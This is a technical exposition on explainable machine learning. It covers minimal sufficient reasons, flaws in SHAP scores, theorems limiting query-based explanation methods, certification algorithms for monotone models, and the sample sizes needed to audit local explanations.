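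Giving one short reason for a decision means choosing among the possible reasons, and the right choice depends on how the reason will be used. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is unbiased, meaning that changing only protected features such as sex or hometown could not alter it, exactly when at least one minimal sufficient reason contains no protected feature. Lisa's grades and exam result form such a reason, which is enough to show that her admission was unbiased. An auditor checking the classifier for bias needs the reason that includes her hometown. To prove that a particular decision was biased, the auditor needs the complete set of reasons, because every one of them must be shown to include a protected feature.

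## Scores that add up and what they leave unsaid

A list of scores is usually much shorter than a full list of reasons, because it has only one number per feature. SHAP's scores also have additive completeness, which makes them look like a full account of the prediction. For an instance x with M features, the property is

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)], the baseline, is the average output over some chosen distribution of inputs. If a lender's model gives an applicant a 30 percent chance of repaying and the average is 70 percent, the scores divide up the whole gap of 40 points and leave none of it unassigned.

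*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that people commonly consider methods with such properties more reliable than simpler ones. Researchers use methods with these properties in cancer diagnosis, intensive care and clinical trial design. In one study of trials, researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

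Additive completeness doesn't justify that inference, because many different lists of scores satisfy its single equation. The pit viper's reptile score is 0.0367 above its baseline. A method could credit all of that to "no hair", which none of the seven trees tests, and the sum would still be right. The Shapley formula rules out this mistake because it gives zero to any feature that never affects the output, but even exact Shapley values don't guarantee validity or completeness over reasons.

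### Equal scores, different reasons

Two different models can get the same scores for the same instance. Consider two models with three binary features each. The majority model returns 1 if at least two features are 1, and the parity model returns 1 if an odd number of them are. Both return 1 for the instance (1, 1, 1). Each model returns 1 for four of the eight possible inputs, so with equal weights both baselines are 1/2. The three features are interchangeable in both models, so each feature gets a third of the remaining 1/2, or 1/6.

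| Model | Output | Baseline | Scores | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| Parity | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | {1, 2, 3} |

Someone who sees only the output, the baseline and the scores can't tell which model produced them. They therefore can't tell whether features 1 and 2 are enough to guarantee the output, as they are in the majority model but not in the parity model, or whether there is one reason or three. Any additively complete method that treats interchangeable features alike must return these scores, so the problem isn't specific to SHAP.

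A feature can also score zero and still belong to a reason for the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a model that returns the value of feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and the value of feature 3 if feature 1 is 0. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the exact Shapley values are 0, 3/8 and 1/8, which add up to the required 1/2. The minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 belongs to the first, but its effects on the average output cancel out. Revealing it raises the average by 1/4 when only feature 2 is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only feature 3 is known. A reader who took the zero to mean "no effect" would miss the first reason.

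### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

Marques-Silva gives an example in which the scores mislead more seriously. A model has four binary features and returns 1 when feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of features 1 to 3 are 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), the model returns 0 because features 1 to 3 are all 1.

The only minimal sufficient reason is {1, 2, 3}, so feature 4 is irrelevant. When those three features are all 1, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 4. Changing any one of them to 0 makes the output 1, so none can be left out.

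A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of revealing the features. For feature 4, by symmetry, the effect of revealing it depends only on how many other features are already revealed.

| Features 1–3 already revealed | Average output before revealing feature 4 | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
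| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so feature 4 scores 11/64, or about 0.172. The baseline is 3/16 and the output is 0, so the four scores must add up to −3/16. That leaves −23/192, or about −0.120, for each of features 1 to 3. The scores have the correct sum, but feature 4 has the largest score even though it is the only feature that doesn't matter to this prediction.

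These values are exact, so the problem does not come from sampling. Better computation would not fix it either, because for a neural network that computed this function, the proven bounds of Boetius and colleagues would only converge to 11/64.

Huang and Marques-Silva measured the two faults separately. To measure estimation error, they compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values on models trained on six small datasets. The software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5 percent of 3,200 instances.

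*Explainability is Not a Game* tests how often the exact values mislead, using all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features and all 16 instances of each. It ranks features by the absolute value of their scores. In 61.7 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one instance. This happened in only about 10 percent of all the instances, so the first figure overstates how often a single prediction is affected. In 1.9 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all.

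The six trained models often had a larger share of instances in which an irrelevant feature was ranked too high, ranging from 3 to 59 percent. Those models had only six to ten yes/no features, and the calculations gave all inputs equal weight. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem also occurs in Boolean functions with arbitrarily many features, but doesn't show how common it is among them.

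### Do the scores answer another question?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that Shapley values average over many inputs, and that feature 4 affects the model's output for some other inputs. For example, the model returns 1 for the input (1, 1, 0, 1), and changing feature 4 to 0 makes it return 0. Inputs with feature 4 set to 1 are more likely to get the output 1, and the score of 11/64 correctly reflects this.

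The signs of the scores also help. Features 1 to 3 have negative scores, meaning that they lowered the output towards 0, while feature 4 has a positive score. A reader who separates the features that favoured the prediction from those that opposed it would correctly put features 1 to 3 in the first group. The example misleads only readers who rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the signs.

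The signs of the scores don't always help, however. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, a college's decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban household, 4 if they study arts and don't, and 0 if they don't study arts. The instance being explained is an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, yet its exact Shapley value is 0. Her urban household gets 1/12 and her science subject gets −1/2.

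A second tree differs only in its predictions for arts students without honours, which are 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 4. With this change, her honours status has the largest score, 5/18.

These numbers make sense as an explanation of how her prediction differs from the average. The first tree's average prediction is 17/12, and hers is lower. Only arts students get the high predictions, so studying science accounts for the difference. But someone who asked why the model predicted 1 activity for her would want to know about her honours status. The article attributes this mismatch to two features of the standard definition, which averages over all sets of features, including those that don't guarantee the prediction, and treats class labels as quantities.

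In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider the objection that relevance and Shapley values are simply different measures. They answer that a feature irrelevant to a prediction should have no importance for it. They also prove that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal adversarial example, which is a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction. This proof adds less than it seems to, because they don't limit how large the changes can be. Without a limit, the features changed in a minimal adversarial example are a contrastive reason, and contrastive reasons contain only relevant features.

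Much of the disagreement is about what "influence" means. Early advocates of Shapley explanations promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of zero. This is true of a feature that never changes the model's output for any input, but the four-feature example shows that a feature can play no part in a particular prediction and still get a nonzero score. The second meaning is more natural here, because the scores are presented as explanations of single predictions. The criticism of how people describe the scores is therefore correct, but it doesn't reveal an error in the mathematics.

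### Corrected scores

The same researchers later traced the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides among features, rather than to Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S), the value assigned to a set of features S. Instead of an average output, v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets credit only when adding it to a set completes a sufficient reason. They prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

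In the four-feature example, features 1 to 3 now get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets zero. For the pit viper, the five features that occur in both minimal sufficient reasons get 4/21 each, tail and venom get 1/42 each, and the other nine get zero. In the ordinary SHAP values of the reptile score, only venom had a nonzero value.

The corrected scores always add up to 1, whatever the prediction, so they no longer divide up the difference between the output and the baseline. They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently. The scores still don't show the reasons for a prediction, since the majority and parity models both get 1/3 for every feature.

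A version that takes less computation sets v(S) to the share of inputs matching the instance on S that get the same prediction. This is the precision of S as a rule, with all inputs weighted equally. The scores no longer depend on the numerical values of the class labels, and the SHAP software needs only a small change. Létoffé and colleagues tried this version on six small decision trees with a total of 112 instances. The original software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 instances, while the modified software did so for none.

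The change doesn't work for every model. If a model outputs only 0 and 1, the change either leaves the scores as they were or reverses their signs. In the four-feature example it reverses them, so feature 4 still has the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the version that takes less computation can still mislead on such models. *The Explanation Game* (2025) continues this work, again keeping Shapley values and replacing the function they divide up.

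### A theorem about small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues avoid the dispute over relevance by testing scores on a practical task people often use them for, predicting how the output would change if one feature changed a little. A rejected applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether its model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

Their theorem covers methods that are additively complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_M(x_M), it gives feature j the score that fⱼ would get by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME lacks additive completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

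Suppose a lender's model uses only income, which is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Under model A, the probability of approval equals the income. Under model B, it rises steadily from 0.25 at an income of 0 to 0.75 at 0.5, then falls steadily back to 0.25 at 1. The applicant's income is 0.625.

Both models give this applicant a probability of 0.625, and both have an average of 0.5, so additive completeness requires the score for income to be 0.125 in both cases. Yet a small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt the applicant under model B. The score, the baseline and the prediction are the same for both models, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the rise would help or hurt.

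The theorem generalises this. A user wants to tell apart two possible behaviours of the model as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value, such as rising and falling. The user applies some test h to the scores, and h may be any rule at all, including one that involves chance. Two numbers measure how good the test is:

- Specificity is the probability that the test correctly accepts the first behaviour, for whichever model with that behaviour makes this probability lowest.
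- Sensitivity is the probability that the test correctly detects the second behaviour, again for the least favourable model.

For every complete and linear method and every test h,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. A perfect test would get 1 for both.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take values outside the interval of interest, and the baseline distribution puts some weight on them. One training example outside the interval can be enough. Second, the model family includes functions that follow either behaviour inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

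In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models that depend only on feature j, each with its assigned behaviour in an interval around the instance. Outside the interval, they bend each function up or down until its average over the baseline distribution reaches the value they need. Because the other features have no effect, linearity and completeness give them scores of zero and give feature j the model's output at the instance minus that average. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore give feature j any score by adjusting the average, without changing the model's behaviour near the instance. Two models that behave in opposite ways there can thus receive identical scores, and no test based only on the scores can distinguish them.

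### Is the worst case a fair test?

A test fails by this standard if it gives the wrong answer for even one model, though it may work for nearly every model that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any short summary of a complicated model will be the same for some different models. Their result is stronger because the two models can differ in exactly the respect the user cares about, at any instance that meets the assumptions. But it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative about typical models.

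The standard is reasonable for anyone who wants a guarantee. Ordinary statistical tests meet a similar one, because their error rate must stay below the stated level for every possibility the null hypothesis allows. The standard is less reasonable for someone who uses SHAP for rough guidance and knows, for example, that the model's probability of approval never falls as income rises. That knowledge would rule out model B.

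To examine more typical cases, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n fixed at 2 or more and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline for which the average of Xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25 and 50 percent of models. This is often better than guessing, but the error rate is high for such simple curves.

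The other evidence comes from experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess positions, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone (a kind of shellfish). The other three were collections of images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset. The networks' average accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 percent.

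For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores could have predicted whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 cut-offs for each score and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

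SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The choice of baseline made some difference for integrated gradients, but there was no way to know in advance which one would suit a given task. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

The experiments don't separate the two faults as clearly as the theorem does. The SHAP scores for the tabular data were estimates from 500 sampled feature sets and 100 background examples, so some of their errors may come from sampling. LIME's better results came from a version that sampled from a narrow region around the instance, whereas the default software for tabular data uses bins and a wide kernel.

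The first test is also unnecessarily strict on SHAP, because it treats a high score as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its slope multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If an applicant's income is below average, its score is negative even when a higher income would increase the output. The test would then infer the wrong direction, although a user who knew the average could calculate the slope exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the test because it matches how others have used the scores, so the results are good evidence against that practice but weaker evidence about how much information the scores contain.

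### Where small changes can be predicted

The theorem does not rule out every way of answering the question. If a user knows that the model is linear, most attribution methods describe its behaviour correctly. For very small changes to a feature, the gradient is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can reach a specificity and a sensitivity of 1 when the neighbourhood is small enough, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing. SHAP fails even for these small changes because its scores depend on the model's outputs for baseline inputs that may be far from the instance.

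For larger changes, the user can skip the scores and query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ, the user tries n random values of it in that range and reports an effect if the output ever moves by more than ε. In a simple version of this task, the test never reports an effect that isn't there, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of queries rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 queries. The user also needs to know L, which has to come from somewhere other than the queries.

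## Why a limited number of queries cannot establish validity

Ignatiev conjectured that the possibility of error is intrinsic to model-agnostic heuristics because methods that don't look inside a model cannot capture all of its properties. A short argument proves him right if the model can be any function. The argument can fail if the user already knows something about the model, and some methods that use only queries then give provably valid explanations.

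### Two models with the same answers

Suppose a procedure explains why a model assigns class c to the instance v by making some queries to the model and returning a set X of features as a sufficient reason. The argument that these queries cannot establish that X is sufficient has five premises.

1. The procedure has no information about the model except the outputs of its queries.
2. At least one input u matches v on X but is not among the queries.
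3. A second model could exist that gives u a different class and agrees with the first model on every other input.
4. Given the same answers, the procedure returns the same explanation. (If it uses random numbers, suppose that they are the same too.)
5. X is valid only if the model returns c for every matching input.

The procedure never queries u, so it receives the same outputs from both models and returns X for both. But the two models give different outputs for u, so at least one of them does not return c for it, and X is invalid for that model. Choosing each query based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because those outputs are the same for both models.

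To guarantee that X is valid for every possible model, the procedure must therefore query every input that matches X. If X leaves r yes/no features free, there are 2ʳ such inputs, so m queries are enough only if r is at most log₂ m. LIME's default of 5,000 queries is enough for 12 free features, which have 4,096 combinations, but not for 13, which have 8,192. If a model has 100 yes/no features, an explanation proved valid with 5,000 queries would have to list at least 88 features. A million queries would allow only 19 free features, and a billion only 29.

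The argument applies to every explanation except the useless one that lists all the instance's values, which a single query can prove valid.

The animal classifier is small enough for exhaustive checking. The six values that guarantee "reptile" for the pit viper leave ten yes/no features free, so someone who can only query the classifier could prove that those values are sufficient with 1,024 queries. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for the neural network that Darwiche describes, which classifies an image as a zero whenever three particular pixels are white. The other 253 pixels have about 10⁷⁶ combinations, and only reasoning over the network itself could establish that none of them is an exception.

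### What random samples support

Suppose an explanation leaves 30 yes/no features free, so about 1.07 billion inputs match it, and exactly one of them is an exception. An analyst who queries 5,000 matching inputs at random has about a 5 in a million chance of finding the exception. For a 95 percent chance, the analyst would need about 3.2 billion random queries. Trying every matching input once would take only a third as many, because random queries can repeat inputs.

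Random samples do support a weaker claim. If a share p of the matching inputs were exceptions, the chance of 5,000 samples all missing them would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.0006. An analyst who sees 5,000 answers that all agree can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.06 percent of the matching inputs are exceptions, which still allows about 640,000 exceptions.

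Anchors also offers a statistical guarantee of this kind. The calculation above applies only if the analyst chooses the explanation before drawing the samples. A search that compares many rules on the same samples and keeps the one with the fewest observed exceptions tends to favour rules whose exceptions happen to be missing from the samples.

### Refuting and proving

For any model, a single query can refute the claim that a rule is sufficient. The toad is a counterexample to the Anchors rule for the pit viper, because it matches the rule but the model does not classify it as "reptile". About 84 percent of the inputs matching that rule get a class other than "reptile", so querying one of them at random would probably have refuted the rule. A query that agrees with the rule eliminates only one possible exception, so such queries prove the rule only if they cover every matching input.

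Contrastive reasons can be proved with few queries because they claim only that some change alters the prediction. Three queries are enough for the pit viper's tail and venom, one that removes both and two that each remove only one. For r yes/no features, a full proof takes at most 2ʳ − 1 queries beyond the original one, however many other features the model has.

Proving completeness over reasons requires showing that the known reasons are sufficient and that no other minimal reason exists. For the pit viper, six queries, one for each contrastive reason, rule out a third minimal reason. Proving that the two known reasons are sufficient takes another 1,536 queries, one for each input they cover. The total of 1,542 is fewer than LIME makes by default. But every yes/no feature added to the model would double the 1,536, even if the model ignored it. Adding 20 such features would raise the total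 to about 1.6 billion.

### Monotone models

The argument from two models depends on the second model being possible. Neural networks can represent any function of yes/no features, even one that makes one exception in a billion, so knowing that a model is a neural network doesn't rule out such an exception. To rule it out, the user needs a specific fact about the model.

One such fact is monotonicity, which means that raising a feature never lowers the output. A lender might train its model so that a higher income never hurts an applicant. In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) show how to find a provably minimal sufficient reason for any prediction of such a model, using only two queries per feature.

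Their example is a model that grades students from A to F on four marks, each out of 10. The score is either 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework or the mark for an optional research project, whichever is higher. A score of at least 9 earns an A. The prediction to be explained is for a student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 0 on the project, which give a score of 9.5.

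The algorithm keeps two inputs, a lower corner and an upper corner, which both start as the student's marks. It frees one feature at a time by setting that feature to 0 in the lower corner and 10 in the upper. If the two corners then get different grades, it restores the student's mark in both.

| Mark freed | Lower corner | Grade | Upper corner | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
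| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A | drop |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A | drop |

The quiz and exam marks are therefore a sufficient reason for the A. Eight queries are enough to prove this for infinitely many students, because any student whose marks lie between the two corners must get a grade between the grades at those corners. A second model that gave one of those students a B would not be monotone.

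When the features and the output are all yes/no, and each feature can push the output in only one direction, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1988 finds a minimal reason with only one query per feature. The animal classifier has this one-directional structure for the question "reptile or not?". A backbone, a tail and venom can only favour "reptile", while feathers, milk, fins and six legs can only count against it. Someone who knew which value of every feature counted most against "reptile" could give the snake those values one at a time, undoing any change that altered the class. After 16 queries, the restored values would form a proven minimal reason. Without that knowledge, checking the same reason takes 1,024 queries.

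Models with thousands of features need a faster algorithm. Suppose every input has a sufficient reason of at most k features. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for monotone models whose number of queries grows as k⁸ log n, where n is the number of features. This grows slowly with n, but k⁸ is already 390,625 when k = 5, so Angluin's method is better unless n is enormous.

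Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, used binary search to reduce the number of queries to about k log n. Suppose a model with eight features returns 1 only if features 3 and 6 are both 1, and all eight features equal 1 in the instance. The algorithm finds the shortest run of features, starting from feature 1, that gives an output of 1 when all later features are set to 0. That run ends at feature 6, so the algorithm keeps feature 6. It then repeats the search among features 1 to 5, with feature 6 held at 1, and finds feature 3. Features 3 and 6 alone give an output of 1, so the algorithm stops.

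With 1,000 features and k = 5, this takes about 55 queries. No method could do much better, because any of about 8 trillion sets of five features might be the only short reason. Each yes/no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so narrowing them down to one takes at least 43 answers.

Using fewer queries depends on changing many features at once. Blanc and colleagues prove that if each query differs from an earlier one in only one feature, the number of queries must grow in proportion to n, even when the model just copies one feature. They also prove that an auditor who sees random inputs instead of choosing queries needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples, even for a monotone model.

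Finding the shortest reason for a particular instance can still take many queries. Gupta and Manoj describe a monotone model that returns 1 if more than k features are 1, and 0 if fewer are. If exactly k are 1, it returns 1 only for one secret set. With k = 10 and all 20 features equal to 1, any eleven features are a sufficient reason for the output. The secret set of ten is also sufficient, but an even chance of finding it takes at least 92,378 queries, more than most users would run to shorten an explanation by one feature.

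All these methods require the user to know that the model is monotone, and queries can't establish that either. A single unqueried input could violate monotonicity, so the user has to know it from another source, such as how the developer trained the model.

### Short reasons and smooth models

A weaker assumption is that every input has a sufficient reason with at most k features, with no monotonicity requirement. This holds for any decision tree of depth k, because the tests along a path fix the output.

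The assumption rules out rare exceptions. If a proposed reason is invalid, some matching input u gets a different class. By assumption, u has its own reason with at most k features, so every matching input that shares those feature values with u is also an exception. These exceptions make up at least one in 2ᵏ of the matching inputs. With k = 5, that is at least one in 32, and if the reason were invalid, the chance that 218 random queries would all miss the exceptions would be less than one in 1,000.

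Finding a reason is harder than testing one. Consider a model that returns 1 only when k particular features have particular values. Until a query hits that combination, every answer is 0 and gives almost no clue about which features matter. Blanc and colleagues use such models to limit how often any procedure can find a valid reason. For any procedure that makes 5,000 queries, with 100,000 features and k = 20, there is some model and instance for which the chance of finding a valid 20-feature reason is less than 1 percent. In general, a procedure needs at least on the order of 2ᵏ queries.

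They also state that about 2ᵏ × k × log n random examples are enough for a simple method that lists every set of k features and crosses out those that an example contradicts. Their proof seems to contain a slip, because it leaves out the probability that a random example matches the instance on a given set of features. For instance, if a model copies feature 1, an example contradicts the set {2} only if it matches the instance on feature 2 and differs on feature 1. The probability of this is 1/4, but the proof assumes it is at least 1/2. With the correction, the same argument gives about 4ᵏ × k × log n.

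For numerical features, it helps to know that the model is smooth, because one query then provides information about nearby inputs too. Létoffé and colleagues give the standard definition of Lipschitz continuity, under which the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than a constant L times the distance between them. Suppose a model approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5, features range from 0 to 1, and L is 4 when distance is the largest change in any one feature. If an input scores 0.9, every input within 0.1 of it scores at least 0.5 and is also approved.

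An analyst could cover the range of one free feature with five such queries, provided every queried input scores at least 0.9. Two free features would take 25 queries, five would take 3,125, and six would take 15,625, so 5,000 queries are enough for at most five free features. The model must also return its score, since the class alone doesn't show how close an input is to the threshold.

### Guarantees that claim less than validity

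A procedure that assumes nothing about the model can still offer a guarantee if it tolerates some exceptions. In 2021, Blanc and colleagues published such an algorithm for models with yes/no features. It chooses features by their effect on noise sensitivity, which is how often the output changes when each feature of a random input is redrawn with a small probability p.

1. Start with an empty explanation.
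2. Estimate how far fixing each remaining feature would reduce the model's noise sensitivity, on average over the feature's two values.
3. Add the feature with the largest reduction, and hold it at the instance's value from then on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the explanation reaches a set length.
5. Query random matching inputs to test whether the share of exceptions is at most ε. If it seems to be higher, return no explanation.

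This works on the example with features i and j, where the greedy version of Anchors failed, because noise sensitivity, unlike precision, distinguishes those two features from the 18 irrelevant ones. With p = 0.1, the model's noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing i or j lowers it to 0.05, while fixing any irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged. The algorithm therefore picks one of the two first and the other next.

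The algorithm's choices for all possible instances would form a decision tree that approximates the model. That tree may be far too large to build, but explaining one instance requires only one path through it.

For an instance drawn uniformly at random from the feature space, the algorithm is guaranteed to find an explanation with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee covers most instances rather than all because the tree's mistakes may be concentrated on a few paths. If ε is 5 percent and δ is 10 percent, the proof requires the tree to agree with the model on 99.75 percent of inputs. Mistakes on the remaining 0.25 percent could still push the explanation error above 5 percent for up to a tenth of instances.

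Those could be the instances that people care about. The 101 animals in the Zoo data make up about 0.05 percent of the feature space, so an algorithm with this guarantee could fail on all of them. Blanc and colleagues name the uniform distribution and the restriction to yes/no features as their main limitations. The theoretical limit on the explanation's length is also very loose. Combining the steps of the proof shows that it grows with the thirtieth power of 1/ε, a factor of about 10³⁹ when ε is 5 percent. The algorithm may produce much shorter explanations in practice, although Koriche and colleagues consider its running time prohibitive.

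*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives a newer guarantee for each particular instance. The method fits a linear formula with at most k nonzero weights that must reproduce the model's output for the instance exactly. It samples altered inputs in which each feature keeps the instance's value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), so a larger σ keeps the samples closer to the instance. For a classifier, the guarantee covers the inputs to which the formula gives the same value as it gives the instance. The share of these that the model classifies differently from the instance is at most (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ times the formula's average error.

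The multiplier allows for the worst case, in which all the formula's errors fall on those inputs. With k = 5, it is 32 if all inputs are equally likely, and about 1.9 if each feature has a 12 percent chance of changing. A tighter guarantee therefore applies to a smaller neighbourhood. If no short linear formula fits the model well, the guarantee is weak.

A procedure can also avoid exceptions altogether by limiting the explanation to inputs already queried. Létoffé and colleagues present such explanations as a rigorous alternative to Anchors, and Marques-Silva and colleagues published efficient algorithms for them in 2025. If the recorded queries are a pit viper, a bear and a hen, "no legs" guarantees "reptile" within that sample. But the model classifies the same snake with fins as a fish, so the explanation is not valid over the feature space.

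Limiting the claim to realistic inputs would be more useful, and Ignatiev notes that exact methods can account for such a limit. Someone who can only query the model would still have to try every realistic input that matches the explanation.

### What is impossible

For an arbitrary model with yes/no features, a procedure must query all 2ʳ inputs that match the fixed features to guarantee that an explanation leaving r features free is a sufficient reason. Any method that uses fewer queries either relies on information about the model from another source or guarantees something weaker than validity.

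Faster computers would not change this, because the answers to the queries don't contain the missing information. Exact methods use a full description of the model, which is enough to determine whether a reason is sufficient, but working out the answer may take too long. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Certification with an NP oracle*, credit Leslie Valiant with observing in 1984 that this check is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

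A limited number of queries cannot guarantee that a heuristic explanation is valid, but the explanation may still be valid. Only tests on trained models can measure how often such explanations are valid.

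## Whether the recipient of an explanation can check it

The person who receives an explanation usually has less information about the model than the procedure that produced the explanation used. A rejected loan applicant sees one decision and one explanation, and can't submit altered applications to test the explanation. But applicants can share the decisions and explanations they receive. Suppose a lender tells one applicant that it refuses everyone who earns under $30,000 and has recently defaulted on a loan. If another applicant who meets both conditions got a loan, the explanation is false.

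*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases an auditor would need to check a provider's explanations. The auditor could be a regulator, a charity or a group of applicants. It has a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but it can't choose the cases or look inside the model. A provider that controls both the model and the explanations can make the explanations misleading, so the auditor doesn't assume they are accurate.

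### Regions and rules

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat the explanation of a case x as a region R that contains x, paired with a simple rule g that should give the same outputs as the model f inside R. With Anchors, R contains every input that matches the anchor's conditions, and g always returns the model's prediction for x. With LIME and gradient methods, g is a linear formula and R is a neighbourhood of x, although these methods rarely state where the neighbourhood ends. SHAP doesn't fit the framework, because its scores specify neither a region nor a rule.

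Two numbers describe an explanation, with z drawn from the real data:

local loss = P( g(z) ≠ f(z) ), among inputs z in R

local mass = P( z is in R )

If an anchor's perturbation distribution is the real data distribution, its local loss is one minus its precision, and the share of the data it applies to is its coverage. A low local loss is weaker than validity, because even a rule with zero local loss can have exceptions among inputs that never occur in the data.

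The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10 percent, and tries to estimate the share of cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average loss, which can't distinguish explanations that are slightly wrong for everyone from ones that are badly wrong for a few people. The number of cases the auditor needs depends mainly on the locality, λ, which is the smallest local mass of any explanation.

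### How many cases an audit takes

One auditing method splits the cases into two halves. For each explanation in the first half, the auditor finds the cases in the second half that fall inside its region and counts how often the explanation's rule gets them wrong. If the second half has 10,000 cases, a region with 1 percent of the data will contain about 100 of them, but a region with a millionth of the data will probably contain none.

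Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of cases this method needs is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the relative error allowed in the threshold and ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.05, the formula gives about 50,000 cases if every region holds at least 5 percent of the data. If the smallest region holds a millionth, it gives 2.5 billion.

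No other method can do much better in the worst case. For any auditor and almost any continuous data distribution, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that some model and set of explanations will defeat the auditor at least a third of the time, unless it has more than

c₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

cases. Here c₀ and c₁ are constants and ε is the larger of the two tolerances, which must be below 1/48. For small ε, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The explanations in the proof are very simple, with rectangular regions and one constant prediction in each.

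The proof has to show that the auditor can fail even after combining weak evidence from many regions. It uses randomly generated models for which the share of bad explanations is either about 1/2 or about 1/2 + 4ε₂. A handful of cases from the same region are equally likely under both possibilities, and the auditor learns nothing until it has on the order of 1/ε cases from one region. With too few cases, both possibilities usually remain plausible, and any single estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

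Because its constants are small, the proof rules out success only for auditors with fewer than about 73,000 cases when the tolerances are 1 percent and the locality is one in a billion. The method above might use billions of cases.

The average loss is also easier to estimate than the share of bad explanations. If every region holds a billionth of the data, a sample of 316,000 cases should include about 100 instances of one case falling inside another's region, and pooling these would give a rough average. A group of users could therefore discover that a provider's explanations are mostly invented, even if the group couldn't tell whether a small minority of its members had received bad explanations.

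### Three spheres

An artificial example shows how small the regions may have to be. A third of the data lies on each of three concentric spheres in d dimensions. The model returns +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball around the case being explained and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat surface and predicts one class on each side.

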